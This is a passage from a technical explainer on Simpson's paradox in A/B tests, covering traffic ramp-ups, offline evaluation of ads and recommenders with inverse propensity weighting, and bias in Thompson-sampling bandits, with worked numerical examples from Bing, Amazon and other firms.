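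Half of the users arrived in each epoch, so weighting the epochs equally gives 0.5 × 2.95 + 0.5 × 4.83 = 3.89% for the current variant and 0.5 × 3.40 + 0.5 × 4.06 = 3.73% for the new one. Apart from rounding and chance, these match the run with a constant split. If each variant's rate in each epoch had stayed the same but more than about 63% of users had arrived in the first epoch, the new variant would have been the better choice.

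The site doesn't need to identify frequent users, because the split is constant within each epoch and random assignment balances the two kinds of user there. The method assumes that users see only the variant they were assigned, which can fail if someone returns on another device and gets a different one.

According to the blog, using only the final epoch, when the split is 50/50, works if that epoch represents the whole population. If the bias comes from differences between days of the week, a final epoch of at least seven days is enough. Using only the final epoch doesn't work when the bias comes from differences between kinds of user and people keep the variant they first received. Everyone who visited in an earlier epoch already has a variant, so the final epoch contains only people who hadn't visited before, few of whom are frequent users. On the football site, the right variant wins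 in the final epoch, but the current variant's lead is 0.77 points there when the true figure is under 0.2.

The bias is smaller if the test admits only a small part of the traffic at first. Most early visitors then remain unassigned, and many of them can enter the test when they come back in the final epoch.

### Weighted averages and regression

Yelp, a site where people review and contact local businesses, also gradually increases the new variant's share of traffic in its tests. In *Analyzing Experiments with Changing Cohort Allocations*, Levin (2021) simulates a Yelp test in which both variants convert 15% of visitors in winter and 30% in spring, when more people plan home improvements. The new variant gets 10% of the traffic in winter and 50% in spring, with 10,000 visitors in each period. Over 5,000 simulated tests, the pooled conversion rate averages 27.5% for the new variant and 20.4%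 for the old one.

The variants differ in total but not in either season, the same pattern as in Yule's antitoxin example, and the ramp-up creates the entire difference. Levin points out that a small change to the numbers would produce a full reversal. The new variant's conversion rate could be up to 7 percentage points lower in both seasons and still be higher in total.

A common check, the A/A test, shows both groups the same version to make sure that the testing system finds no difference. Microsoft's slides recommend it for catching bugs, but an A/A test with a constant split would not detect the problem in Levin's simulation, because the false difference appears only when the split changes.

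Levin gives two corrections. One is a weighted average over the periods, which puts both variants at 22.5% in the football site example. The other is a regression that predicts conversion from the variant and the period. In one simulated dataset with no true difference, the regression estimated the new variant's effect at 0.7 points, with a standard error of 0.7. In another with a true effect of 5 points, it estimated 5.7. Levin found that the two methods performed about equally well over many simulations, but sees practical advantages in regression. Standard software reports its standard errors, and it extends easily to tests whose split also varies by region.

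The two methods agree less well when the effect changes over time, which Levin's simulations could not show because they gave the new variant the same effect in both periods. A regression of this kind assumes a constant effect and gives more weight to periods with a more even split, because they contain more information about the difference. With equal numbers of users in each period and splits of 90/10 and 50/50, the weights are 26% and 74%. Applying these weights to the football site gives the current variant a lead of 0.45 points, nearly three times its lead with equal weights.

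Regression can even give the overall effect the wrong sign. Suppose a new variant gains 1 point in the first period and loses 0.5 in the second. With the periods weighted equally, it gains 0.25 points overall, but the regression estimate is a loss of 0.10. An analyst can avoid this by estimating a separate effect for each period and averaging them in proportion to the number of users.

Changes over time matter even when the split stays constant. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues show that effects such as the time of day can make a test inefficient or invalid if the analysis handles them badly, and they propose an estimator that companies can use without rebuilding their testing systems. Bandit algorithms make the problem harder because they change the split continually.

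### Mixes that the treatment changes

Even with a constant split, the treatment can move users between slices, as the lighter pages did in the loading-speed example. Imagine an app with 300 users in each group and an optional feature. The treatment makes the feature harder to use, so the occasional users give it up and also visit the app a little less:

| Average visits per month | Control | Treatment |
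|---|---|---|
| 100 enthusiasts | 12 (use the feature) | 12 (use the feature) |
| 100 occasional users | 8 (use the feature) | 7 (stopped using it) |
| 100 others | 4 (never used it) | 4 (never used it) |
| **All feature users** | 10 | 12 |
| **All non-users** | 4 | 5.5 |
| **Everyone** | 8 | 7.7 |

The average rises among feature users because the less active ones have left that group, and it rises among non-users because the newcomers are more active than the existing non-users. A report sliced by feature use would show the treatment ahead in both slices, although it helped nobody and made a third of users visit less. This is again a strict Simpson reversal, but unlike in the Friday and Saturday example, the overall comparison is correct. Under the causal rule, this is because the treatment can change whether someone uses a feature but not which day it is.

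Spotify's *What is Simpson's Paradox?* says that the paradox appears when a treatment changes who ends up in which subgroup, and that unequal subgroup sizes confound the overall comparison. The second claim is true of a ramp-up, but not of a properly randomised test in which the treatment caused the unequal sizes.

The total can also mislead when the metric averages over units other than those randomised. The Morning Paper's *A dirty dozen* (2017), a summary of a paper by Dmitriev and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a test on the MSN website in which links opened in a new browser tab. Microsoft randomised users, but the affected metric was the average load time across page loads, and the treatment changed which page loads were included.

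For example, suppose 100 people in each group open the homepage, which takes 2 seconds to load. In the control group, links open in the same tab, so all 100 people press the back button to return, and the browser reloads the stored homepage in 0.8 seconds. In the treatment group, links open in a new tab and the homepage stays open, so only 20 people reload it, also in 0.8 seconds. The average load time is 1.4 seconds in the control group and 1.8 seconds in the treatment group. The treatment average is 29% slower because there are fewer fast reloads, even though each kind of load takes the same time in both groups.

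Dividing the total waiting time by the number of *users* gives 2.8 seconds for the control and 2.2 for the treatment. Random assignment determines the number of users in each group, so the comparison is fair, and it shows that people spent less time waiting with the treatment. Whether to use the per-user figure depends on the question. A team worried about slow servers would compare first loads separately and find no change.

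An online advertising platform may assign users to ad A or ad B at random but then choose which users in each group see the ad, based on who it predicts will respond. The two ads can therefore reach different mixes of users. Braun and Schwartz (2021) separate these two decisions and show how the second can undo the benefit of the first. For example, suppose ad A raises purchases by 6 points among runners and 2 points among everyone else, while ad B raises them by 5 and 1. If the platform shows ad A to an audience that is 20% runners and ad B to one that is 80% runners, ad A's average effect is 2.8 points and ad B's is 4.2.

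Ad A is better for both groups but appears worse in total. Braun and Schwartz identify conditions under which the advertiser cannot detect such a reversal, because it does not observe the relevant types of user. The advertiser can still use the total to learn which campaign does better with the platform's current targeting, but not which ad people respond to more.

### The sample-ratio check

The standard way to detect a faulty split is to count the users in each variant and use a binomial or chi-squared test to check whether the numbers differ from the intended split, such as 50/50, by more than chance would allow. Experimenters call such a difference a sample-ratio mismatch. Kohavi, Longbotham and Walker (2010), in *Online Experiments*, warn that even a split of 50.1% to 49.9% can bias important metrics by almost 0.5%, depending on the cause. For instance, if the smaller group has lost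 0.4% of its users, none of whom would have bought anything, its purchase rate will be about 0.4% too high.

Users missing from a test group are rarely typical. In one Microsoft test, the control site sent visitors from outside the United States to an international site that did not record data in the same system, so the control group lost its foreign users. In a test on Bing, a configuration error put all Microsoft employees in the control group. Both faults change the mix of users in the groups and are visible in the user counts.

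Small tests can miss such faults. With 1,000,000 users, a split of 50.1% to 49.9% is 2 standard errors from an equal split and is barely detectable. With 100,000 users, the same split is only 0.6 standard errors away and looks like chance.

The check cannot detect an unequal mix if the numbers are as planned. Microsoft's two-day example passes on both days, with exactly 1% of users in the treatment on Friday and 50% on Saturday, but comparing the days would show that the treatment's share had changed. The app with the optional feature also passes, because each variant has 300 users, but counting feature users would show 200 in the control group and 100 in the treatment group. For the MSN test, the analyst would have to count page loads as well as users.

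Even groups of the right size can differ by chance. Microsoft's experimentation group describes a test on the Edge browser that changed only how the browser stored some data. A measure of user engagement fell, with a p-value of 0.01, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in one test out of a hundred. Nobody could explain the fall, and no other metric supported it. Microsoft uses the case to introduce a check that compares the two groups' behavior before the test. If the treatment group was already less active, some or all of the apparent effect comes from the mix of users in the two groups. Such an imbalance can also hide a real improvement.

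### Deciding on the total or on segments

Practitioners get conflicting advice about slices, which they usually call segments. In the title of its help page on Simpson's paradox, Optimizely recommends using segments to "Discover possibilities", "not shipping decisions". It wants customers to base decisions on the overall result and treat segments as a source of ideas. Analytics Toolkit's *Segmenting Data for Web Analytics* draws the opposite lesson from the paradox and tells readers to "Segment, segment, segment!"

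Optimizely's advice suits a randomised test with a constant split, no missing users and a metric that averages over users. The overall result is then an unbiased estimate of the average effect, and searching through segments mostly adds chances for error. With 20 independent segments and no real effect in any of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level. The standard error for a segment with a twentieth of the users is also more than four times that of the overall result. A team that finds a surprising gain in one segment, such as tablet users, should test it again before acting on it.

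Analytics Toolkit applies its advice to controlled tests but considers it more important for observational data, such as reports on advertising campaigns without randomly assigned audiences. The case for segmenting such data is strong because campaigns can reach quite different mixes of people, and differences between their totals may reflect only who saw each campaign.

Ramp-ups fall outside this division because they are randomised tests in which the plain total is wrong. An analyst who follows Optimizely's advice has to standardise over the epochs first and treat the result as the total. This avoids the risks of searching through segments, because the changes in the split determine the epochs and the analyst cannot choose the most flattering ones.

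Slicing the results can also reveal faults in a test. Kohavi and colleagues describe a test in which the treatment was ahead by 2%. Plotting the results by hour showed a seven-hour jump, which they traced to an editorial error that had made the two versions of the site differ. Without those hours, the treatment had no lead. A strict reversal, in which the treatment wins every segment but loses in total, is also suspect. In a large test with a constant split, chance is unlikely to explain it unless the differences are tiny. Either something has disturbed the mix of users or the treatment has moved users between segments, and the analyst should find out which before acting on either result.

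A company that can show different variants to different users has another reason to look at segments. If the fantasy football site shows everyone the same variant, the current one is the better choice, with about 3.9% of users buying a premium account. Showing the new variant only to frequent users would raise this to about 4.4%, provided the site can identify them before choosing a variant.

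## Evaluating ads and recommendations from logged data, since 2012

A company cannot run an A/B test for every idea its engineers have. Bottou and colleagues note that each test of Bing's advertising system requires engineers to implement the change fully, typically lasts a couple of months and takes up some of the limited traffic. Engineers therefore also use offline evaluation, which estimates how a new model would have performed from logs of what the current system showed and how people responded.

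Logs are hard to use for evaluation because the old model determined what went into them. They contain clicks and ratings only for items that people saw, and the old model showed some items far more often than others, mostly to people it predicted would like them. Two ads in the same log can therefore have very different mixes of users and searches. Any information the old model used to select items can be a common cause of what people saw and how they responded, as phone age is in the app example.

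### The Bing table

Bing placed some ads above the search results and others in a less noticeable sidebar. A model estimated each ad's chance of a click without considering the other ads on the page. Bottou and colleagues asked whether the estimate for the second ad above the results should also depend on the estimate for the top one. From three hours of traffic, they drew 2,000 pages on which the top ad's estimated chance was below 15% and 2,000 on which it was at least 15%. The table shows how often users clicked the *second* ad:

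| Top ad's estimate | All pages | Second ad's estimate low | Second ad's estimate high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 124/2,000 (6.2%) | 92/1,823 (5.1%) | 32/176 (18.1%) |
| High | 149/2,000 (7.5%) | 71/1,500 (4.8%) | 78/500 (15.6%) |

The original table shows a strict Simpson reversal. When the top ad has a high estimate, the second ad is clicked more often overall but less often in both slices. The second ad has a high estimate on 25% of the pages where the top ad does too, compared with 9% of the others. The table contains small errors (71/1,500 is 4.7%, and the slices in the first row add up to 1,999 pages), but they don't affect the pattern.

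Bottou and colleagues think the most likely explanation is the user's intent. Someone who searches for "car insurance" is more likely to be shopping than someone who searches for "common cause principle", and shoppers click more ads in every position. Intent therefore raises both the top ad's estimate and the clicks on the second ad. The second ad's own estimate also depends on the search, so slicing the data by that estimate removes some of the influence of intent. Within the slices, the data suggest that a strong top ad takes clicks away from the ad below it.

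They don't trust this second reading either, because it assumes that the second ad's estimate captures intent well enough and that nothing else connects the two ads. An unknown common cause could reverse the conclusion again. The counts are also too small to be conclusive. The pooled gap is about 1.6 standard errors, and the gap in each slice is less than one.

Even if Bing read the data correctly, it could not tell from them whether to change the model. The new input would lower the click estimates for second ads on commercial searches. More of these ads would then miss the minimum score for a place above the results and end up in the sidebar, where they get fewer clicks. Bottou and colleagues expect that Bing would probably lose clicks and money, even though the estimates had become more accurate.

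### Inverse propensity weighting

A more reliable method is to make some of the system's choices random and record the odds. The propensity of an item is the probability that the system would show it in a given situation. Inverse propensity weighting, often shortened to IPS for inverse propensity scoring, uses these probabilities to estimate the average result of a new model:

Estimated result = (1/*n*) Σ *r* × π(*a* | *x*) / *p*

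The sum runs over all *n* records in the log. In each record, *r* is the outcome (1 for a click and 0 for no click), *a* is the item shown, *x* is the situation and *p* is the item's propensity under the old system. The term π(*a* | *x*) is the probability that the new model would have shown the same item.

Suppose a search engine shows either ad A or ad B on each of 20,000 searches, half of them commercial. On commercial searches, it picks A with a probability of 90%. On the others, it picks B with a probability of 90%. The log contains these clicks:

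| | Commercial searches | Other searches | All searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad A | 900/9,000 (10%) | 20/1,000 (2%) | 920/10,000 (9.2%) |
| Ad B | 120/1,000 (12%) | 270/9,000 (3%) | 390/10,000 (3.9%) |

B has the higher click rate for both kinds of search, but A's pooled click rate is more than twice B's. To estimate what would happen if the engine always showed B, the analyst ignores the records with A and divides each click on B by its propensity. The 120 commercial clicks are divided by 0.1, which gives 1,200, and the other 270 are divided by 0.9, which gives 300. That makes 1,500 clicks over 20,000 searches, or 7.5%. The same calculation for A gives 1,000 + 200 = 1,200 clicks, or 6.0%.

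These are the standardised results with equal weight on the two kinds of search, but the analyst could compute them using the recorded propensities, without knowing which searches were commercial.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many logs, because the weights offset how often the old system chose each item. A commercial search has a one in ten chance of showing B and counts ten times when it does, so on average it counts once. The propensities must be correct, and the old system must have had some chance of showing every item that the new model might choose. The new model also must not change how people respond to a given item. Bottou and colleagues state this last condition explicitly because advertisers may change their bids and users may learn to ignore irrelevant ads.

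The method is unstable when the engine rarely made the choice being evaluated. If it had shown B on only 0.1% of commercial searches, the log would contain about ten such records, probably with one or two clicks. Each click would count 1,000 times and add 5 percentage points to the estimate for always showing B. The true rate is 7.5%, but the estimate would be about 1.5% with no clicks, which would happen more than a quarter of the time, and 11.5% with two.

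Bottou and colleagues control this by discarding records whose weight exceeds a limit. The estimate is then too low, but they can calculate the maximum shortfall. If the analyst in the example discards the commercial records with B, the remaining records contribute 1.5%, and the half of the searches with no usable evidence could add anything from 0 to 50 percentage points. A wide range of this kind means the old system rarely tried what the new one would do, so the company should randomise differently. If the uncertainty comes mainly from chance, the company should collect more of the same data.

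They also checked the method against live traffic. For five weeks, on a sample of 22 million result pages, Bing multiplied the minimum score an ad needed to appear above the search results by a random number, usually between about 0.5 and 1.7. They used this log to estimate the ads, clicks and revenue per page that other minimum scores would have produced. Bing also ran a separate share of traffic with the minimum lowered by about 18%, and the results closely matched the estimates. The randomisation slightly increased the number of ads above the search results but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue. The match is good evidence for the method within the range Bing tried, but the estimates became much more uncertain outside it.

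### Popular items in recommender tests

Most public data for testing recommendation systems contains no propensities. Researchers usually hide a random part of the logged ratings, train a model on the rest and check how highly it ranks the hidden items that each user liked. In *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2020), Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis argue that this method favours models that behave like the system that collected the data.

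They trained 104 models, which differed in algorithm or size, on four datasets:

- MovieLens has 1 million film ratings from 6,000 users.
- Netflix has 607,000 ratings from 10,000 users.
- Yahoo! has 300,000 music ratings from 15,400 users, of whom 5,400 also rated ten randomly chosen items.
- Coat has about 7,000 ratings from 290 people, who each rated 24 coats they had picked and 16 random ones.

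The random ratings in Yahoo! and Coat show how the models compare when no system or user has selected the items.

The true propensities were unknown, so Jadidinejad and colleagues estimated them from how often users had rated each item. They then divided the items into low-exposure and high-exposure slices. The high-exposure slice contained just 4 items in MovieLens, 18 in Netflix, and 5 each in Yahoo! and Coat.

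The table gives the nDCG scores of one pair of models for each dataset, with the better score in bold. nDCG is higher when a model places the items a user liked nearer the top of its list. The abbreviated model names refer to standard recommendation algorithms.

| Dataset and models | All test ratings | Low-exposure items | High-exposure items | Random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens: BPR / WMF | **0.373** / 0.369 | 0.339 / **0.350** (99% of ratings) | **0.695** / 0.418 (1%) | No data |
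| Netflix: MMMF / MF | **0.269** / 0.263 | 0.236 / **0.242** (90%) | **0.271** / 0.229 (10%) | No data |
| Yahoo!: BPR / MF | **0.270** / 0.266 | 0.218 / **0.250** (92%) | **0.622** / 0.330 (8%) | 0.169 / **0.172** |
| Coat: GMF / SVD | **0.245** / 0.244 | 0.199 / **0.215** (93%) | **0.612** / 0.434 (7%) | 0.248 / **0.264** |

None of these is a Simpson reversal under the strict definition, because in every dataset one model wins the large slice and the other wins the small one. They are cases of masking, in which a few popular items outweigh the rest. On Yahoo! and Coat, the model that wins the large slice also does better on random items, which supports the view that the pooled score picked the wrong winner. MovieLens and Netflix have no random ratings to check this against.

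Both models in each pair are also tested on the same ratings, so a strict reversal would be impossible if nDCG were a simple average over ratings. But nDCG depends on all of a user's test items together. On Netflix, for example, MF scores 0.242 and 0.229 in the two slices but 0.263 overall, which is higher than any average of the two.

As a remedy, Jadidinejad and colleagues propose a stratified evaluation, which scores each slice separately and weights it by its share of the test ratings. For MovieLens this gives 0.343 for BPR and 0.351 for WMF, so the winner changes from BPR to WMF. But the weights still come from the old log. With a simple average, such as a plain click rate, they would give exactly the pooled result again, so the correction works only because of how nDCG combines items.

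Over all 104 models, the stratified ranking was closer to the ranking on random items. Jadidinejad and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With stratification, τ rose from 0.622 to 0.710 on Yahoo! and from 0.202 to 0.283 on Coat, which are the improvements of 14% and 40% given in the paper's summary. Ignoring ties, the share of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order rose from about 81% to 86% on Yahoo! and from about 60% to 64% on Coat. The relative gain in τ is larger on Coat mainly because the starting value was so low.

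The improvement was not significant for some of the short lists that a user would see, including the top 10 and top 20 on Yahoo! and the top 20 on Coat. A simpler method, which left out the five most exposed items and used only the large slice, did at least as well on full rankings, with a τ of 0.722 on Yahoo! and 0.509 on Coat. On Yahoo!, though, it did worse than the stratified method for short lists.

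It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from the deployed systems. An item may have many ratings because a recommender promoted it or because people who like it seek it out, and the estimated propensities cannot distinguish these two causes. In Coat, participants chose which 24 coats to rate.

### Recorded and estimated propensities

In the same study, inverse propensity weighting had a τ of 0.644 on Yahoo! and 0.225 on Coat, and neither was a significant gain over the ordinary test. But the study estimated propensities from popularity, so its result is weak evidence of how the method performs when a company sets the propensities itself, as Bing did.

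Khatami, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation*, compared several corrections on Coat, again with estimated propensities. They trained one model on the ratings of self-chosen coats and looked for the test that came closest to its score on random coats. The score was AUC, the probability that the model ranks a coat the user liked above one the user did not:

| Test data | AUC |
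|---|---|
| Random coats (the benchmark) | 0.791 |
| Self-chosen coats, uncorrected | 0.751 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.760 |
| Stratified evaluation | 0.760 |
| Khatami and colleagues' resampling method | 0.772 |

All three corrections closed part of the gap, and the stratified evaluation had no advantage over weighting. Khatami and colleagues' method, which resamples the data to weaken the link between exposure and response, closed the most. The comparison involves one model and 290 users, so the differences may be due to chance. It also measures how accurately a test scores that model, whereas Jadidinejad and colleagues checked whether a test ranks many models correctly.

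Companies that run their own systems can avoid guessing the propensities. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) describes how Netflix chooses artwork and video previews for its members. On part of its traffic, Netflix randomises the choice and records each propensity when it shows the item. Its main offline measure applies inverse propensity weighting to these records. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Semantic ID Recommenders* (2026) describes a large online shop whose recommender samples items with probabilities based on their scores, so engineers can recover the propensities from the log.

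Recorded propensities do not make the estimates precise. According to *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026), offline evaluation remains far less accurate than A/B testing, so companies typically use it for a first screening and make the final decision with an A/B test.

### An audit with randomly inserted videos

Researchers have few datasets for checking a correction. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* (2026) lists only three public datasets with unbiased test data, including Coat and Yahoo!. KuaiRand, a log from a short-video platform, allows another kind of check because the platform occasionally replaced a recommended video with a random one.

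In *When Category Means Move*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used it to audit a common type of report that ranks content categories by average engagement. They kept only the 12,472 users and 5,486 videos that appeared in both the normal and the random records. On average, users watched 34% of a normally recommended video but only 13% of a random one, as expected if the recommender matches videos to people.

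Across 38 categories, the normal averages differed from the random ones by 19 percentage points on average. Most of this was a general rise across all categories. Removing it left a difference of 5 points, and seven of the top ten categories were the same in both records. Zhang and colleagues then split the differences into performance and mix parts, using the average of the two mixes rather than choosing one. Unequal mixes of videos within categories accounted for 27% of the full difference, but 51% of what remained after removing the general rise. Mix therefore had more influence on how the categories compared than on their overall level.

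Subtracting each user's average and then resetting the overall level to that of the random records reduced the error by 80%, but most of that reduction came from the reset, which cannot change a ranking. The remaining error fell by 21%, and the ranking did not reliably improve. Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence that the adjustment led to better choices of top categories.

Recent random data helped more. Each category's error was measured in one period of about a week and subtracted from its average in the next. This reduced the average error from 18.5 points to 2.5, compared with 5.3 when the same amount was subtracted from every category. A company that uses this method has to keep showing some users random videos.

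Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew every propensity exactly. When the simulated recommender rarely showed the items needed for the comparison, the weighted data held only about as much information as 5% of its rows. Inverse propensity weighting then had more than twice the error of the cruder adjustment for user averages. Collecting five times as much data per user roughly halved the error of inverse propensity weighting.

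### When new models learn from old choices

In *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025), Merkov, Rohde and colleagues find the work of Jadidinejad and colleagues hard to apply to real recommenders. That work uses standard rating datasets, whereas companies such as the advertising firm Criteo, where Merkov and colleagues work, train models to predict clicks. A company also knows everything its system used to make a recommendation, so it can in principle adjust for all of it.

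They argue that engineers often drop information that an earlier model used. In the two-ad example, the old system considered whether a search was commercial. If engineers drop that feature to simplify the next model and then train it on the old log, the model will learn that users click A 9.2% of the time and B 3.9%. It will show A to everyone, although B is better on both kinds of search. Dropping the feature would have been harmless if the old system had not used it either.

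Merkov and colleagues simulate a team that adds a feature one day and removes it the next. The click rate drops when the simpler model first runs, because its training data comes from the day the system used the feature. The rate recovers a day later, once the simpler model has produced its own log. But in an A/B test, the problem can last as long as the test. If only one variant uses the feature and both train on their combined logs, the simpler variant keeps training on choices that depended on a feature it lacks. The test then makes the variant with the feature look better than it is.

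*Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) describes a bias that usually favours the existing system. At Roblox, the gaming platform where Zheng and Zhao work, a new variant typically starts with a small share of users. Most of its training data comes from the old model, and creators have no reason yet to adapt their content to it. A redesign of thumbnail images showed no significant effect in two A/B tests, but analyses after each launch found an improvement. Changes to ranking models also seemed to do better after launch than in their tests.

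Zheng and Zhao give no figures for these cases, and a comparison after launch usually lacks a randomised control group, so something else may have caused the improvements. Training each variant only on data from its own users would address both this bias and the one that Merkov and colleagues simulate. But each model would then have less data, and Zheng and Zhao warn that this approach can be prohibitively expensive for a large system.

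## Tests that reallocate traffic automatically, since 2017

A manual ramp-up changes the traffic split a few times during a test, while a bandit algorithm changes it continually based on the results so far. Optimizely released two such algorithms in 2017. According to its *History of Stats Accelerator and multi-armed bandits*, some customers wanted to earn as much as possible during the test, for example from a short Black Friday promotion, while others wanted to find a statistically significant winner as quickly as possible. Both algorithms can give the variants unequal mixes of good and bad days without anyone changing the settings.

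### How Thompson sampling works

For yes/no outcomes such as conversions, Optimizely's earning algorithm uses Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Before the test, treat every conversion rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for each variant.
2. As results arrive, update each variant's curve of plausible rates. The curve gets narrower as the variant gets more users.
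3. For each new user, draw one rate at random from each curve and show the variant with the highest draw.

Each variant's share of traffic then equals the current probability that it is best. If 10 of 100 users converted with variant A and 12 of 100 with variant B, B gets about 67% of the next users. If 100 of 1,000 converted with A and 120 of 1,000 with B, B gets about 92%. Many systems recalculate the shares once a day or once a week instead of after every user.

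The method assumes that each variant has a fixed conversion rate. If every variant's rate rises at the weekend, the calculation counts the extra conversions as evidence about the variants shown then.

### Optimizely's example and a version that reverses

Optimizely illustrates the problem with a test that gets 1,000 users a month in November and December. The true conversion rates are 10% for the control and 20% for the treatment in November, and 20% and 30% in December. Traffic is split 50/50 in November, then 75% to the control and 25% to the treatment in December.

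Control: (50 + 150) / 1,250 = 16.0%

Treatment: (100 + 75) / 750 = 23.3%

The estimated gap is 7.3 points, although the true gap is 10 points in both months. In the control group, 60% of users came in December, compared with only 33% in the treatment group. This imbalance masks part of the gap, but no split could reverse it at these rates, because the control's rate in its best month (20%) is no higher than the treatment's in its worst.

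A smaller lead is easier to overturn. Suppose the treatment is only 2 points better and the good month comes first, so the true rates are 20% and 22% in December, then 10% and 12% in January. The test starts with an equal split. After December's results, Thompson sampling would give the treatment about 78% of January's users:

| | December | January | Both months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 100/500 (20%) | 22/220 (10%) | 122/720 (16.9%) |
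| Treatment | 110/500 (22%) | 94/780 (12%) | 204/1,280 (15.9%) |

This is a strict Simpson reversal. The algorithm caused it by sending more traffic to the better variant just before conversions fell. If the test continued, the control would get nearly three quarters of February's traffic.

### The feedback loop

Rising rates can do more lasting damage. Suppose variant A is always 1 point better than B. So far, A has converted 900 of 9,000 users and B 90 of 1,000. Then a sale raises the true rates to 20% and 19%, and 2,000 users arrive each day. The table assumes that the bandit updates once a day and that users convert at exactly the true rates:

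| | Split that day (A/B) | A's running average | B's running average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | | 900/9,000 (10.0%) | 90/1,000 (9.0%) |
| Sale, day 1 | 83/17 | 1,232/10,660 (11.6%) | 155/1,340 (11.6%) |
| Sale, day 2 | 48/52 | 1,424/11,620 (12.3%) | 353/2,380 (14.8%) |
| Sale, day 3 | 0/100 | 1,424/11,620 (12.3%) | 733/4,380 (16.7%) |

B's average rises faster because B has fewer earlier users to dilute the sale's effect. By the end of day 2, that day accounts for 44% of B's users but only 8% of A's. B then gets more traffic, which raises its average further, while A's average stays where it was because hardly anyone sees A. If the sale lasted a week, B would keep nearly all the traffic for more than a week after the sale ended.

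Kim (2026), in *Odds-Ratio Thompson Sampling*, tested how large the shared swings must be to cause this. In simulations with ten variants, Thompson sampling still settled on the best one when the swings were up to twice the gap between neighbouring variants, but failed when they were six times the gap. With an equal split, the same running averages identified the best variant at every swing size, so the drift did harm only when the split was also changing.

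### What happened at Amazon

*Best of Three Worlds* (Fiez, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) reports on tests of marketing content at Amazon. In its opening case, a marketer uses Thompson sampling to compare an existing message A with a new message B. After day 8, most of the traffic goes to A. On day 14, a significance test shows no clear difference, because B has had too few users. A few days later, the marketer sees from the daily results that B had the higher rate on most days, although A had the higher running average. Fiez and colleagues call this Simpson's paradox, but it falls just short of their formal definition, which requires one variant to win every day.

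They also ran live tests in which half of the users went to Thompson sampling and the other half to their own algorithm, with the same content in both halves. In one test with four variants, their algorithm dropped variant 1 as a clear loser after two weeks. The half that used Thompson sampling went the other way:

- **Days 22 to 25:** All the variants did worse. Variant 1 had almost no users, so its running average stayed the same while the others fell.
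- **Days 26 to 30:** Variant 1 now looked better by comparison and got more traffic. All the variants improved in these days, and variant 1's average gained the most.
- **After day 30:** Variant 1 got nearly all the traffic until the end of the test.

Towards the end, variant 1 was still worse than the average of the other three. Nearly everyone in the Thompson sampling half was seeing variant 1 by then, and that half earned less per user than the other half, which was split equally between variants 2, 3 and 4. Comparing variants within the other half would not have shown whether variant 1 had become the best after day 14, because that half had stopped using it.

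In a second test, Thompson sampling sent most users to the variant with the lowest estimate in the other half. An analyst running a standard significance test halfway through would have declared that variant a winner. The number of conversions lost was negligible because the variants were nearly equal. In another test, where rates drifted only mildly, Thompson sampling earned 2.45% more than the other algorithm. Fiez and colleagues ran dozens of these tests and picked out the most interesting ones, so their examples show that the failure happens on live traffic but not how often.

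### Fewer conversions than a fixed split

The main reason to use Thompson sampling is to get more conversions during the test, but drift can prevent that too. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog applied it to the simulated fantasy football site, where users who prefer the new variant tend to arrive first. In 267 of 300 simulations, Thompson sampling got fewer conversions than an ordinary A/B test. It also usually picked the wrong variant.

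The new variant is better for a little under half of the week. By the time it falls behind, the bandit has usually sent nearly everyone to it and collects almost no evidence about the current variant. In the remaining runs, enough users happened to see the current variant for the bandit to switch to it. The simulation was built to demonstrate the problem, so its 267 failures in 300 runs are not an estimate of how often bandits fail in practice.

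### Optimizely's epoch estimator

The bias has two causes, the drift and the changing split. Optimizely chose to correct for the split because it knows the split exactly, whereas it would have to estimate the drift. Like the correction for the football site's ramp-up, its method weights each epoch (a period with a constant split) by its share of all users:

Estimated gap = Σ (*n*ₖ / *n*) × (treatment rate in epoch *k* − control rate in epoch *k*)

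Here *n*ₖ is the number of users in epoch *k* and *n* is the total. The formula gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 points in the November and December example, and the correct 2 points in favour of the treatment in the version that reverses.

Optimizely tried the method on simulated tests with 600,000 users, a control and six other variants, only one of which was truly better than the control. The control's conversion rate cycled between 10% and 15%. The company's software is supposed to keep false discoveries, meaning declared differences that are not real, to 10% of all discoveries. Without the correction, up to 25% of the bandit's discoveries were false. With it, the share was about the same as with a fixed split. The corrected bandit took slightly longer to find real differences than the uncorrected one, but it was still much faster than a fixed split.

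These figures come from a company describing its own product and cover one scenario. The correction also changes only the estimate. As Kim points out, the algorithm that divides traffic still tracks each variant separately, so it can keep sending users to the wrong one while the results page shows the right winner.

### Cumulative gain

Fiez and colleagues reach almost the same estimate by asking how many conversions a variant would have earned if it had received all the traffic. They call this its cumulative gain:

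*G* = Σ *n*ₜ μₜ

where *n*ₜ is the total number of users on day *t* and μₜ is the variant's true conversion rate that day. To estimate it, they use inverse propensity weighting, with *r*ₜ for the variant's conversions on day *t* and *p*ₜ for its propensity that day:

Estimated *G* = Σ *r*ₜ / *p*ₜ

In the December and January example, the treatment gets 110/0.5 + 94/0.78, or about 340 conversions, and the control gets 100/0.5 + 22/0.22 = 300. Over 2,000 users, the rates are 17% and 15%, so the treatment is ahead again.

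A variant that is truly better every day must have the higher cumulative gain, because each day counts equally for both variants. The *estimate* can still reverse under the formula as written, although Fiez and colleagues say it can't. Suppose a 50/50 split sends 480 users to A, of whom 49 convert, and 520 to B, of whom 52 convert. A has the higher rate, 10.2% against 10.0%, but dividing by the planned share of 0.5 gives A 98 conversions and B 104. Dividing by the actual shares, 48% and 52%, puts A ahead again. Optimizely's estimator avoids this problem by using the actual rates within each epoch.

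### Dropping losers instead of chasing winners

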